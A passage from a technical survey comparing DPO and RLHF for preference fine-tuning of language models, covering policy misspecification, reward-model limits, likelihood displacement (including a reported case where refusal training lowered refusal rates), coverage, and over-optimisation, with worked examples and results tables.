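| KTO | w₊σ(z − ρ) if good, w₋σ(ρ − z) if bad | Each label compares a response with a threshold | β log u, but only the side of the threshold matters | No probability for responses below the threshold, if any are above it |
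| SimPO | −log σ( difference in (β/n) log π − γ ) | Bradley-Terry if γ = 0 | (β/n) log π | exp( n(r + c)/β ) |
| ADPO | −Σ log σ(d_i) | Bradley-Terry at every position | β log u for each token, normalised at each prefix | π_ref × exp(r*/β), normalised token by token |
| Nash learning with a KL penalty | Depends on the algorithm | Any preference probabilities | No fixed reward; the win rate depends on the opponent | π_ref × exp(win rate against π/β), normalised |

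## Does the guarantee hold for a model with limited parameters?

The derivations of optimal policies so far assume that training can produce any distribution over responses. A neural network can produce only the distributions that correspond to some setting of its parameters, and these make up its policy family. Theorem 1 still matches every reward class to a policy, but training cannot reach that policy if it lies outside the family.

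The judges in this section follow the Bradley-Terry model, so some reward always fits their preferences. However, a model with limited parameters cannot represent most rewards. Near its starting point, a model with 8 billion parameters can change its implicit rewards in at most 8 billion independent directions, far fewer than the number of possible responses to a single prompt. DPO may still work, because the rewards behind real preferences may be close to ones that the model can represent.

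### DPO as a projection

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does when the true reward r* is not expressible. Suppose the judges compare responses y and y′ n(y, y′) times. Since the excess loss is a weighted KL divergence between true and fitted preference probabilities, DPO finds the implicit reward r̂ that minimises

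Σ n(y, y′) × KL( σ( r*(y) − r*(y′) ) ‖ σ( r̂(y) − r̂(y′) ) )

among those the policy family can express. Geometrically, the expressible rewards form a surface inside the space of all rewards, and DPO projects r* onto it. If r* is on the surface, the result is r* itself, however often the judges compare each pair. If not, the counts determine which point on the surface is closest.

RLHF with an accurate reward model searches the same family of policies for the one with the highest KL-regularised objective. That policy cannot have a lower expected reward than the starting policy, because the starting policy is also in the family and has a KL penalty of zero. DPO has no such guarantee, since it minimises errors in predicted preferences.

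### An example with one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate the problem with three responses whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each response has probability 1/3. Subtracting 1 from every reward leaves the preferences unchanged. The rewards become 1, 2 and 0, and the starting policy's expected reward is 1.

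Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0. The family can thus express only rewards that put response 3 exactly halfway between the other two, but the true rewards put it last. The three comparisons call for different values of the parameter:

- Response 1 beats response 3 with log-odds of 1, which requires βθ = 1.
- Response 2 beats response 3 with log-odds of 2, which requires βθ = −2.
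- Response 2 beats response 1 with log-odds of 1, which requires βθ = −0.5.

DPO has to compromise, and the most common comparison has the most influence. With 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 and 5 of each other pair, the minimum at β = 1 is θ = 0.40. Response 1 rises from 33% to 47%, although it is only second best. Response 2, the best, falls to 21%, and the expected reward falls to 0.90. The loss depends only on βθ, so the same data give θ = 0.20 at β = 2. The expected reward is then

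(e^0.2 + 2e^−0.2) / (e^0.2 + e^−0.2 + 1) = 2.859 / 3.040 = 0.940,

which is still below 1.

Direct optimisation of the reward would move θ the other way. The derivative of the expected reward is the average of r(y) × d log π(y)/dθ over the policy's responses. At θ = 0, the derivatives of the three log-probabilities are 1, −1 and 0, so the gradient is

(1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) + 0 × 0) / 3 = −1/3.

The KL penalty has zero slope at the starting point, so RLHF lowers θ for every β. A small increase in θ moves probability from response 2 to response 1 and leaves the probability of response 3 almost unchanged. Fitting the comparisons of responses 1 and 3 still raises θ, because the family has no other way to represent their difference in reward.

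The result depends on the balance of the comparisons. With 10 comparisons of each pair, DPO reaches θ = −0.43 and an expected reward of 1.17. With the original proportions, neither more data nor a better optimiser would help. A lack of coverage by the reference policy is not the cause, since that policy gives every response a probability of 1/3.

The direction reverses only if the data are quite lopsided. If the other two pairs are equally common, comparisons of responses 1 and 3 must make up more than about 65% of the data. If developers draw both responses in a pair independently from one distribution, with responses 1 and 3 equally common, the direction reverses when the best response makes up less than about 12% of the draws. Drawing the pairs from the reference policy would prevent the reversal here.

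### AuxDPO's extra variables

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a trainable offset δ to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. The loss for a pair becomes

−log σ( r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) + δ(y_w) − δ(y_l) ).

Without a restriction, the offsets δ(y) could fit all the preferences by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires the average of δ(y) × ∇log π(y) over the reference policy's responses to be zero at the starting parameters. The offsets can then represent only the part of the reward that has no effect on the first policy-gradient step.

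In the example, this condition is (δ₁ − δ₂)/3 = 0, so responses 1 and 2 must have the same offset. Let d be that shared offset minus the offset of response 3. The preferences then require βθ + d = 1 and −βθ + d = 2, which gives d = 1.5 and βθ = −0.5. All three comparisons now fit exactly, so their frequencies no longer matter. In the paper's simulations, AuxDPO reached θ = −0.50 with both sets of counts.

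| Policy at β = 1 | θ | Probabilities of responses 1, 2, 3 | Expected reward | KL-regularised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly comparisons of 1 and 3 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| AuxDPO, either set of counts | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
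| Best policy in the family | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.15 |
| Best policy without restrictions | none | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | 1.58 | 1.31 |

AuxDPO stops halfway to the best θ because its theory replaces the RLHF objective with an approximation around the starting policy. The approximate optimum, θ = −1/(2β), is accurate when β is large and the policy changes little. At β = 10 it is −0.050, while the exact value is −0.053. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the error vanishes as β grows. There is no such guarantee for small β, though the error may be harmless. At β = 0.1 the approximation gives −5 instead of −20, but both values give response 2 more than 99% of the probability.

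### Testing AuxDPO on language models

The researchers also fine-tuned all the parameters of three language models. They used RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten possible answers each. They turned the MMLU-Pro questions into pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. In one setting, they trained on 80% of a benchmark and tested on the rest. In the other, called "transfer", they trained on UltraFeedback. The table shows the percentage change, relative to the original model, in how often a model scores the chosen response above the rejected one.

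| Model | Benchmark | DPO, same dataset | AuxDPO, same dataset | DPO, transfer | AuxDPO, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RewardBench 2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
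| Qwen3 0.6B | RewardBench 2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in every case but did not always beat IPO, which gained 14.6% for Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU-Pro in the transfer setting.

The researchers also had Llama 3.1 8B write its own answers to MMLU-Pro questions. The original model answered 25.4% correctly. After training on UltraFeedback, accuracy was 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO, 32.6% with DPOP (a variant that penalises lowering the chosen response's probability) and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on MMLU-Pro itself gave 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

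These gains are large, but it's doubtful that they come from correcting the projection. If limited capacity were the cause, AuxDPO's lead should shrink as more parameters become trainable. Gopalan and colleagues varied the share of trainable transformer blocks from 25% to 100%, and also tried training only the last block or a small LoRA adapter. They report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO in the two most restricted settings. But the gaps in the table come from models with every parameter trainable, which are the least likely to lack capacity.

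The constraint on the offsets also works differently in a large model. A training batch contains a few responses, and each response's gradient has billions of components. Such gradients are normally linearly independent, so only zero offsets satisfy the constraint exactly within a batch. The implementation for large models instead uses a penalty that allows small violations, and another term to keep the offsets away from zero. The offsets may therefore help for some other reason, such as reducing the pressure to fit every pair. They also raised memory use from about 29 to 82 GiB on six of the eight GPUs.

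### When the reward model is limited too

RLHF avoids the failure in the one-parameter example only if its reward model can represent the true rewards. If the reward model were limited, as DPO is in that example, to rewards that put response 3 halfway between the others, it would learn the same rewards as DPO. The best policy for those rewards is the one DPO finds.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods for each combination of limits, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. It measures performance by the KL-regularised objective under the true reward.

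| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy family contains the optimal policy** | Both methods find it | DPO finds it; RLHF may not |
| **Policy family does not** | RLHF finds the best policy in the family; DPO may not | Either can do better |

In the last case, the two methods tie if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards.

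Online DPO, which collects new comparisons of responses from the current policy, can do better than both in that situation. In the one-parameter example at β = 1, sampling both responses from the current policy gives θ = −0.87 and an expected reward of 1.36, close to the best in the family. But Shi and colleagues construct a case with an expressible true reward and a limited policy family where online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to imitate RLHF's objective.

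They tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, with another model supplying the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was limited, and worse when only the reward model was. It also did worse when both were limited, with the reward model the more restricted of the two. The curves agree with the theory, but they come from one small model with three training runs per setting.

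Large language models usually fall into the last case of the table, where the theory does not predict which method performs better. The reward model can be much smaller than the policy, as in a system Shi and colleagues cite, which pairs a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

They also cite the 2023 DPO paper as evidence that DPO does better than PPO when the reward model is weak. But in that paper's film-review experiment, DPO did better even when PPO had direct access to the true reward, so a weak reward model can't be the whole explanation.

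### Why the policy may have more to learn

Even with enough capacity, DPO may need more data than training a reward model does. In the token-level derivation, the policy's implicit reward for a token includes the change in the soft value function. The policy therefore has to learn how each token affects the value of the possible continuations, whereas a reward model only has to score the finished response.

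Shi and colleagues compare DPO with reward learning on a task with two-token responses. The first token's reward depends on only k of its d features, but the soft value function also depends on the others, so the policy has to estimate all d parameters. After n comparisons, a reward model that exploits the sparsity has a mean squared error in reward differences of at most order (k log d)/n, up to a small confidence term. DPO's error is at least of order d/n once n is large. If d = 1,000 and k = 10, DPO's bound is about 14 times the reward model's, ignoring constants.

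That ratio depends on how simple the reward is. Shi and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuned reward models used 4.2% to 7.5% of their features. At 5%, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 3. The (k log d)/n rate also requires a search that is impractical in high dimensions. A practical estimator has a guarantee of only √((k log d)/n), which shrinks more slowly with more data. The proof is for two tokens and does not directly extend to longer responses.

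In a test with GPT-2 Large, reward models and DPO models were trained on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs. The reward models did better than DPO's implicit rewards as the number of pairs fell, which fits the prediction.

### Can a reward model help if it learns from the same data?

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that a reward model contains no information about preferences beyond what is in its training data, and that generating more responses doesn't add any. They prove that RLHF and DPO have the same solution if optimisation is exact, the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, and the policy family contains the optimum.

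In practice, an online version of DPO did better than ordinary DPO in an experiment with Pythia models and the Reddit summarisation data. A DPO policy and a reward model were trained from the same checkpoint on the same preferences. For the online method, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new preference pair. Both methods used the DPO loss with the same settings and number of gradient steps, but the online method won more comparisons judged by GPT-4o. It also improved a policy already trained with ordinary DPO, without any new human judgments.

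Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the benefit of online training. Nearly tripling the number of prompts used for it barely changed the result, so the benefit does not seem to come from the amount of generated text. A reward model that scored the whole response predicted held-out preferences better than one that summed token log-probabilities. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

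The favoured explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, a difference called the generation-verification gap. On this account, the reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rules, whereas DPO has to find a good policy directly.

If online training helps because judging a summary is easier than writing one, its advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Online training improved the win rate by only about 1% for two-word summaries, and it gave no improvement when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a particular human-written summary. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing that reference summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Both results support the explanation, although two-word summaries also leave less room for any method to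 improve.

### From small policies to large language models

The proofs about limited policies show that RLHF can keep its advantage over DPO even with unlimited comparisons. If the generation-verification gap explains the advantage instead, DPO is only slower to learn and should eventually catch up as the dataset grows. Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of preference data and found that RLHF's advantage stayed roughly constant, at 10 to 12 percentage points. They suggest that the full dataset is still far too small to determine the best policy, but a limited policy family would also produce a constant advantage.

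The one-parameter example proves that DPO can lower expected reward under ideal training, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in a large model. In the example, a single parameter has to fit three comparisons. The version of UltraFeedback used to test AuxDPO has about 340,000 pairs, so an 8-billion-parameter model has over 20,000 parameters per pair. Such a model can probably fit almost all the pairs. If it does, their relative frequency has much less effect on the minimum of the loss, and the model's behaviour on other responses depends on the finite dataset and the path of training.

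Still, language models share parameters between prompts, so a change that fits common comparisons could worsen the fit to rare ones. A direct test would keep the judges' preferences fixed, vary how often each kind of pair appears, and check whether a large model's ranking reverses. Gopalan and colleagues ran this test only on the three-response policy. In their language-model experiments, they varied the method, the dataset and the number of trainable parameters. The case for a separate reward model may be stronger in longer tasks, where Swamy and colleagues expect a wider gap because planning makes good behaviour harder to produce than to recognise.

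## What does training on a finite dataset produce?

A model that fits every preference pair in its training data can still behave in many different ways. Each pair constrains one number, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's, divided by the same ratio under the reference policy. The DPO loss doesn't depend on whether the chosen response became more probable, or on the probabilities of responses that appear in no pair.

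Suppose the reference policy gives three responses, A, B and C, probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. The data contain one pair, in which the judge chose A over B, and β = 1. Training could end at either of these policies:

| Policy | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (in no pair) | Ratio of A to B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.693 |
| First outcome | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.470 |
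| Second outcome | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.470 |

In the second outcome, A's probability has halved. The loss has still fallen, because B's probability fell by a larger factor. C has gained all the probability that A and B lost. C may be a terrible answer, but the loss is the same as in the first outcome.

B also remains more probable than A in both outcomes, which need not be a mistake. If 62.5% of judges prefer A to B, the preference log-odds are log(5/3), and both policies have raised the ratio of A's probability to B's by a factor of exactly 5/3. Both are therefore exactly optimal for comparisons of A with B, however many judgments the developer collects.

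### Contextual preference accuracy

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* uses contextual preference accuracy to measure how often a policy has shifted probability towards the response the judge prefers. Like the loss, this accuracy measures the policy relative to the reference policy. A pair counts as half if the ratio of its two responses' probabilities is the same as under the reference policy, so the reference policy scores 50%. The best possible value is the rate at which judges agree with the majority, which is 62.5% for the pair above.

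A predictor that can give each pair its own probability reaches this best value whenever it minimises the expected DPO loss. Away from the minimum, the square-root bound on the shortfall is loose, since an excess loss of 0.01 guarantees only that the policy is within 14 percentage points of the best.

Both outcomes in the table get the same score. The measure does not depend on the size of the change, the raw probabilities or what happens to C. It also averages over responses in the comparison data, which may differ a lot from those the trained policy generates. The paper presents it as a measure of one property of the policy and does not claim that a higher score means better responses.

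### Ranking accuracy

A stricter test is whether the trained policy gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, call the share of pairs that pass this test the ranking accuracy. They measured it for open models such as Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT, Zephyr 7B DPO and Tulu 2 7B DPO, using 1,000 examples from each of several preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and SHP. Most of the models scored below 60%. (On UltraFeedback the test was harder, because a model had to put four responses in the right order.)

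The AlpacaFarm dataset records how many annotators preferred each response, so Chen and colleagues could calculate what an exactly optimal policy would score. The optimal policy's ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is the reference policy's ratio multiplied by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β), where α is the share of annotators who preferred the chosen response. The idealised figures in the table are medians over a range of β values.

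| Model | Ranking accuracy | Idealised | Per-token ranking accuracy | Idealised, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

Length probably explains why the first column is below 50%. Chosen responses tend to be longer, and every extra token lowers a response's probability. Adjusting for length brings the models only slightly above chance.

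The idealised figures are somewhat too high because they treat a unanimous vote as near-certainty, although a few annotators can agree by luck. Nobody outside the companies knows whether some of these models had trained on similar data, so the gap may include both failures to fit the training pairs and failures to generalise from them.

Chen and colleagues looked at the first possibility alone by training GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and checking how the models ranked the training pairs. At the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the gap in pairs that were already ranked correctly.

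Their explanation starts from how strongly the reference model prefers the rejected response. If that response is e^c times as probable as the chosen one under the reference policy, the ranking becomes correct only when the pair's loss falls to log(1 + e^(−βc)). With β = 0.1 and c = 1, that is 0.644, just below the starting value of 0.693. But the probabilities of long responses can easily differ by a factor of e^50, and the loss then has to fall to 0.0067. At that loss, the pair's weight in the gradient is about 75 times smaller than at the start, so the pair barely affects training. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs hardest to correct were indeed much longer.

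A model with low ranking accuracy may still have learned something about preferences. Nikulkov's models, trained with a DPO-style objective, gave the preferred response the higher implicit reward in 78% to 84% of held-out pairs. Nikulkov used different models and data from Chen and colleagues, but ranking accuracy and implicit-reward accuracy can also differ within a single model, as both outcomes in the first table show. Chen and colleagues' figures are for models from 2023 and early 2024, and their training experiments used only one dataset, but the threshold formula is a property of the loss and applies to any model.

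### Likelihood displacement

In practice, the loss often falls while the chosen response becomes less probable, which is the second outcome in the first table. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability moves to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between training examples, long responses or the initial SFT. Razin and colleagues removed most of these factors by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompts came from the Persona dataset and asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the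 tokens that gained probability. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, and "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that gained. Some of the largest falls were harmless. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the probability went to variants such as "yes". Displacement also occurred without the initial SFT, and with IPO in place of DPO.

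The cause lies in how a language model computes its probabilities. The network turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, the unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two. A gradient step on the DPO loss moves the hidden embedding in the direction

unembedding of the chosen token − unembedding of the rejected token.

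Every other token's logit then changes too, by an amount that depends on how well its unembedding lines up with this direction.

A toy model with two dimensions shows how "Yes" can gain from a comparison of "No" with "Never". The first coordinate measures how positive a word is, and the second measures how emphatic it is. The direction of the step is "No" minus "Never", which is (−1, 0) − (−1.5, 1) = (0.5, −1).

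| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | 0.60 | 0.415 |
| Never (rejected) | (−1.5, 1) | −1.75 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Yes | (1, 0) | +0.5 | 0.30 | 0.565 |

"Never" is both more emphatic and more negative than "No", so moving away from it means moving in the positive direction. With β = 1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.252, and the most probable answer changes from "No" to "Yes".

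The toy model changes only the hidden embedding. Real training also changes the unembeddings, which directly raises the chosen token's logit, so whether that token's probability rises or falls depends on which effect is stronger. Razin and colleagues prove that, other things being equal, the chosen token loses more probability when its unembedding is more similar to the rejected token's.

For longer responses they derive a score from the hidden embeddings. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions of the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected response. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

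CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖².

A high score predicts displacement. The researchers sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

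### When training to refuse produces compliance

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. The researchers always ranked a refusal above a non-refusal, and used a reward model to rank responses with the same label. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

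The models already refused most requests before training, and for over 70% of the prompts both responses in the pair were refusals, much like "No" and "Never". Training lowered the probability of both refusals, and part of that probability went to compliance. No pair favoured compliance over refusal, so the increase in compliance was not a trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

The researchers tried three remedies:

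- Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but with more than that the rate fell again.
- Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen response, prevented the fall but raised the refusal rate by less than filtering did.
- Training on responses from a varied set of models, with human labels, avoided displacement altogether.

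Discarding 95% of the pairs raised the refusal rate. Training the model less would have left that rate roughly where it was, so reduced training alone doesn't explain the increase. General instruction-following probably doesn't need such filtering. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves models there, which suggests that much of the displacement is benign.

### Must the chosen response lose probability?

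Rafailov and colleagues argued in *From r to Q* that falling probabilities are what one should expect. Take the average implicit reward over responses drawn from the reference policy. By the definition of KL divergence,

average of β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over y from π_ref = −β × KL(π_ref ‖ π).

At the start of training both sides are zero. A KL divergence is positive whenever two policies differ, so the average implicit reward has to fall as soon as the policy changes.

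This implies little about any particular response. In the three-response example from the beginning of the report, the implicit rewards at the optimum average −0.250 over the reference policy's responses, as the formula requires, but the best response, A, has become more probable.

Developers often begin with SFT on the chosen responses, as the 2023 DPO paper recommends. If we also assume that the resulting reference policy matches the distribution of chosen responses, then they are typical samples from it, and the argument implies that their average implicit reward must fall. In an experiment with Reddit summaries, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses fell when SFT came first. Without SFT, the implicit rewards of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

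Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that the assumption is unrealistic. It is more natural to draw both responses in a pair from the reference policy and let a judge choose between them, so the chosen responses are better than typical samples. In the three-response example, pairs drawn this way give the chosen responses an average implicit reward of almost exactly zero at the optimum and the rejected ones an average of −0.50, so training need not make the chosen responses less likely.

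The refusal experiment falls outside the special case for the same reason, since the models wrote both responses. The general formula also doesn't explain why Llama's refusal rate fell from 74% to 33%. A rise to 99% would have lowered the average implicit reward too, because both changes move the policy away from the reference.

A fall in the chosen response's probability can still be the right outcome when the best response is missing from the data. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses that have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and a policy whose logits are linear in the features. The reference policy gives each response a probability of 1/3. Judges compare only the first two and prefer the second with log-odds of 1. The second response's features lie halfway between the others', so if β = 1, training raises the second response's logit 1 above the first's and the third's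 1 above the second's. The fitted probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%, so the chosen response has lost probability to one that no judge has seen. This policy is optimal if the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, but it is bad if the third response is really the worst, and the data would be the same in both cases.

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, trace the ambiguity to the preference pairs. Two good responses, two poor ones, or one of each can all produce the same label, although a model should imitate both responses in the first case and avoid both in the second. Their method, RDPO, also uses a rating gap, an estimate of how much better the chosen response is. It subtracts a multiple of this gap inside the logistic function of the DPO loss, so a clear win requires a larger shift than a narrow one. RDPO's average win rate across three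 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters was higher than those of DPO, IPO and SimPO. The gap resolves only part of the ambiguity, because a gap of one point could separate two excellent answers or two terrible ones.

### Coverage

How badly DPO can go wrong on unseen responses depends on the data's coverage. Song and colleagues assume the pairs come from the reference policy, and measure its coverage of a policy π by the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Global coverage means some constant C bounds this ratio for every policy. If the policy can be any distribution, it can put all its probability on the reference policy's least likely response, so C must be at least the number of possible responses.

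The proof that DPO needs global coverage uses a reference policy that never produces one of three responses. The training data contain only the other two. Suppose the model learns even their absolute rewards to within 0.1, which is more than preference data can determine. Both implicit rewards may then be too low by 0.1. With β = 1, this multiplies both probabilities by e^(−0.1), or 0.905, and leaves 9.5% of the probability for the third response. With β = 0.1, the factor is e^(−1), and the third response can receive 63%. The difference between the first two rewards is still exactly right, so the DPO loss is at its minimum. But the KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, so the KL-regularised objective is minus infinity.

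The construction shows a solution that the loss permits, but gradient descent may not find it. The construction also uses a reference probability of exactly zero, which no real language model assigns. In the displacement experiments, however, training started from ordinary models and did move probability to responses outside the data.

RLHF is safer here because it measures the KL penalty on responses sampled from the policy being trained, so the penalty applies as soon as the policy starts to generate the third response. Song and colleagues show that this bounds the divergence whenever the reward model's outputs lie between −R and R. The reference policy scores at least −R on the objective, so the optimal policy must too. Since the optimal policy's expected reward is at most R, its KL divergence is at most 2R/β.

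That bound can be large. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, it allows a divergence of 20, enough for a response's probability to rise from one in a hundred million to nearly one. The guarantee for RLHF therefore also requires coverage, but only of policies within this distance of the reference, whereas DPO's guarantee requires coverage of all policies.

### How does the implicit reward rank unfamiliar responses?

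Coverage matters less if a model generalises well from the responses it has seen, but DPO seems to be at a disadvantage here. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model, which computes a score by applying a linear layer to the same language model's hidden embedding. Even when the two share the training data, loss and starting network, the implicit reward generalises worse, especially to data unlike the training set. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) had already identified this weakness in DPO.

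Razin and colleagues present theory and experiments suggesting that the implicit reward relies more on superficial, token-level cues than an explicit reward model does. The toy model with "No" and "Never" illustrates how this can happen. "Yes" was in no comparison, but after training its implicit reward is log(0.565/0.30) = 0.63, while that of "No" is −0.37. Used as a reward model, the policy would now rank "Yes" first because of where the unembedding of "Yes" lies. An explicit reward model doesn't use the unembeddings of a response's tokens to compute the score, so it avoids this source of error. It can still make other errors, and RLHF will reinforce any overrated responses that the policy samples.

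### Over-optimisation

These errors can grow as training continues. Chen and colleagues tracked Pythia 2.8B during DPO training and had GPT-4 judge its responses at intervals. Win rate and ranking accuracy both rose at first. Later the win rate fell, while ranking accuracy kept rising and the loss on test pairs kept falling. This over-optimisation differs from ordinary overfitting, which would raise the test loss.

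*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback. DPO's win rate against the initial model rose during the first few epochs (passes through the data) and then dropped significantly. Stopping at the lowest validation loss didn't pick the best checkpoint, so a developer would have to judge the model's responses during training to find it.

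Their theory uses a version of coverage that averages over responses. For one policy π and one prompt, it is the sum of π(y)²/π_data(y) over all responses, where π_data is the distribution that supplied the data. Suppose the data contain three responses with frequencies of 60%, 39.9% and 0.1%. A policy that always gives the first response has a value of 1.7, while one that always gives the third has a value of 1,000, the largest for any policy. DPO's guarantee depends on the largest value, because an overestimate of the rare response's reward could lead the policy to favour that response. A method with a single-policy guarantee needs a low value only for the policy it has to match, which here might be the one that always gives the first response.

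χPO has such a guarantee if the pairs come from the reference policy. In UltraFeedback they come from a pool of other models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, doesn't need to know them. It splits the data into a few parts and trains a separate policy on each with a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss. The final probability of a response is proportional to the lowest that any of these policies gives it, after a rescaling that makes them comparable. A response that one policy likes because of a quirk in its share of the data will usually get a low probability from another.

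| Win rate against the initial model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with an SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are 1.2 to 1.6 points. Each figure comes from the method's best epoch, so the comparison doesn't account for the difficulty of finding that epoch in practice. PEPO's win rate also levelled off in longer training instead of falling, if it used enough policies. Using too many left each policy with too little data, and the results got worse.

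The proof is less relevant to language models than the experiments are. It treats every response as a separate item, and the number of comparisons it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses. Text has far too many possible responses for the guarantee to be useful. Barla and colleagues say the main open problem is extending the proof to general policy classes. PEPO also has to run several policies whenever it generates text, because it doesn't produce a single set of weights. It therefore suits the last stage of training better than the middle, where recipes like Olmo 3's use DPO.

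### What do fresh samples change?

The other way to deal with poor coverage is to let the policy generate text during training. Song and colleagues tested a version of this, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), that needs no reward model and no labels for the generated responses. It keeps the DPO loss on the original pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from the current policy's responses. In the experiment, the policy summarised Reddit posts and GPT-4 judged the summaries.

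| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, HyPO | KL from reference, DPO | KL from reference, HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

HyPO stayed much closer to the reference policy. Its lead in win rate is convincing for the larger model. For the smaller one, each figure averages three runs that varied by about 2.4 points, so the lead is only about twice the standard error. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, with only the last four layers trainable, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn dialogues, the score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 with DPO but was 8.09 with HyPO.

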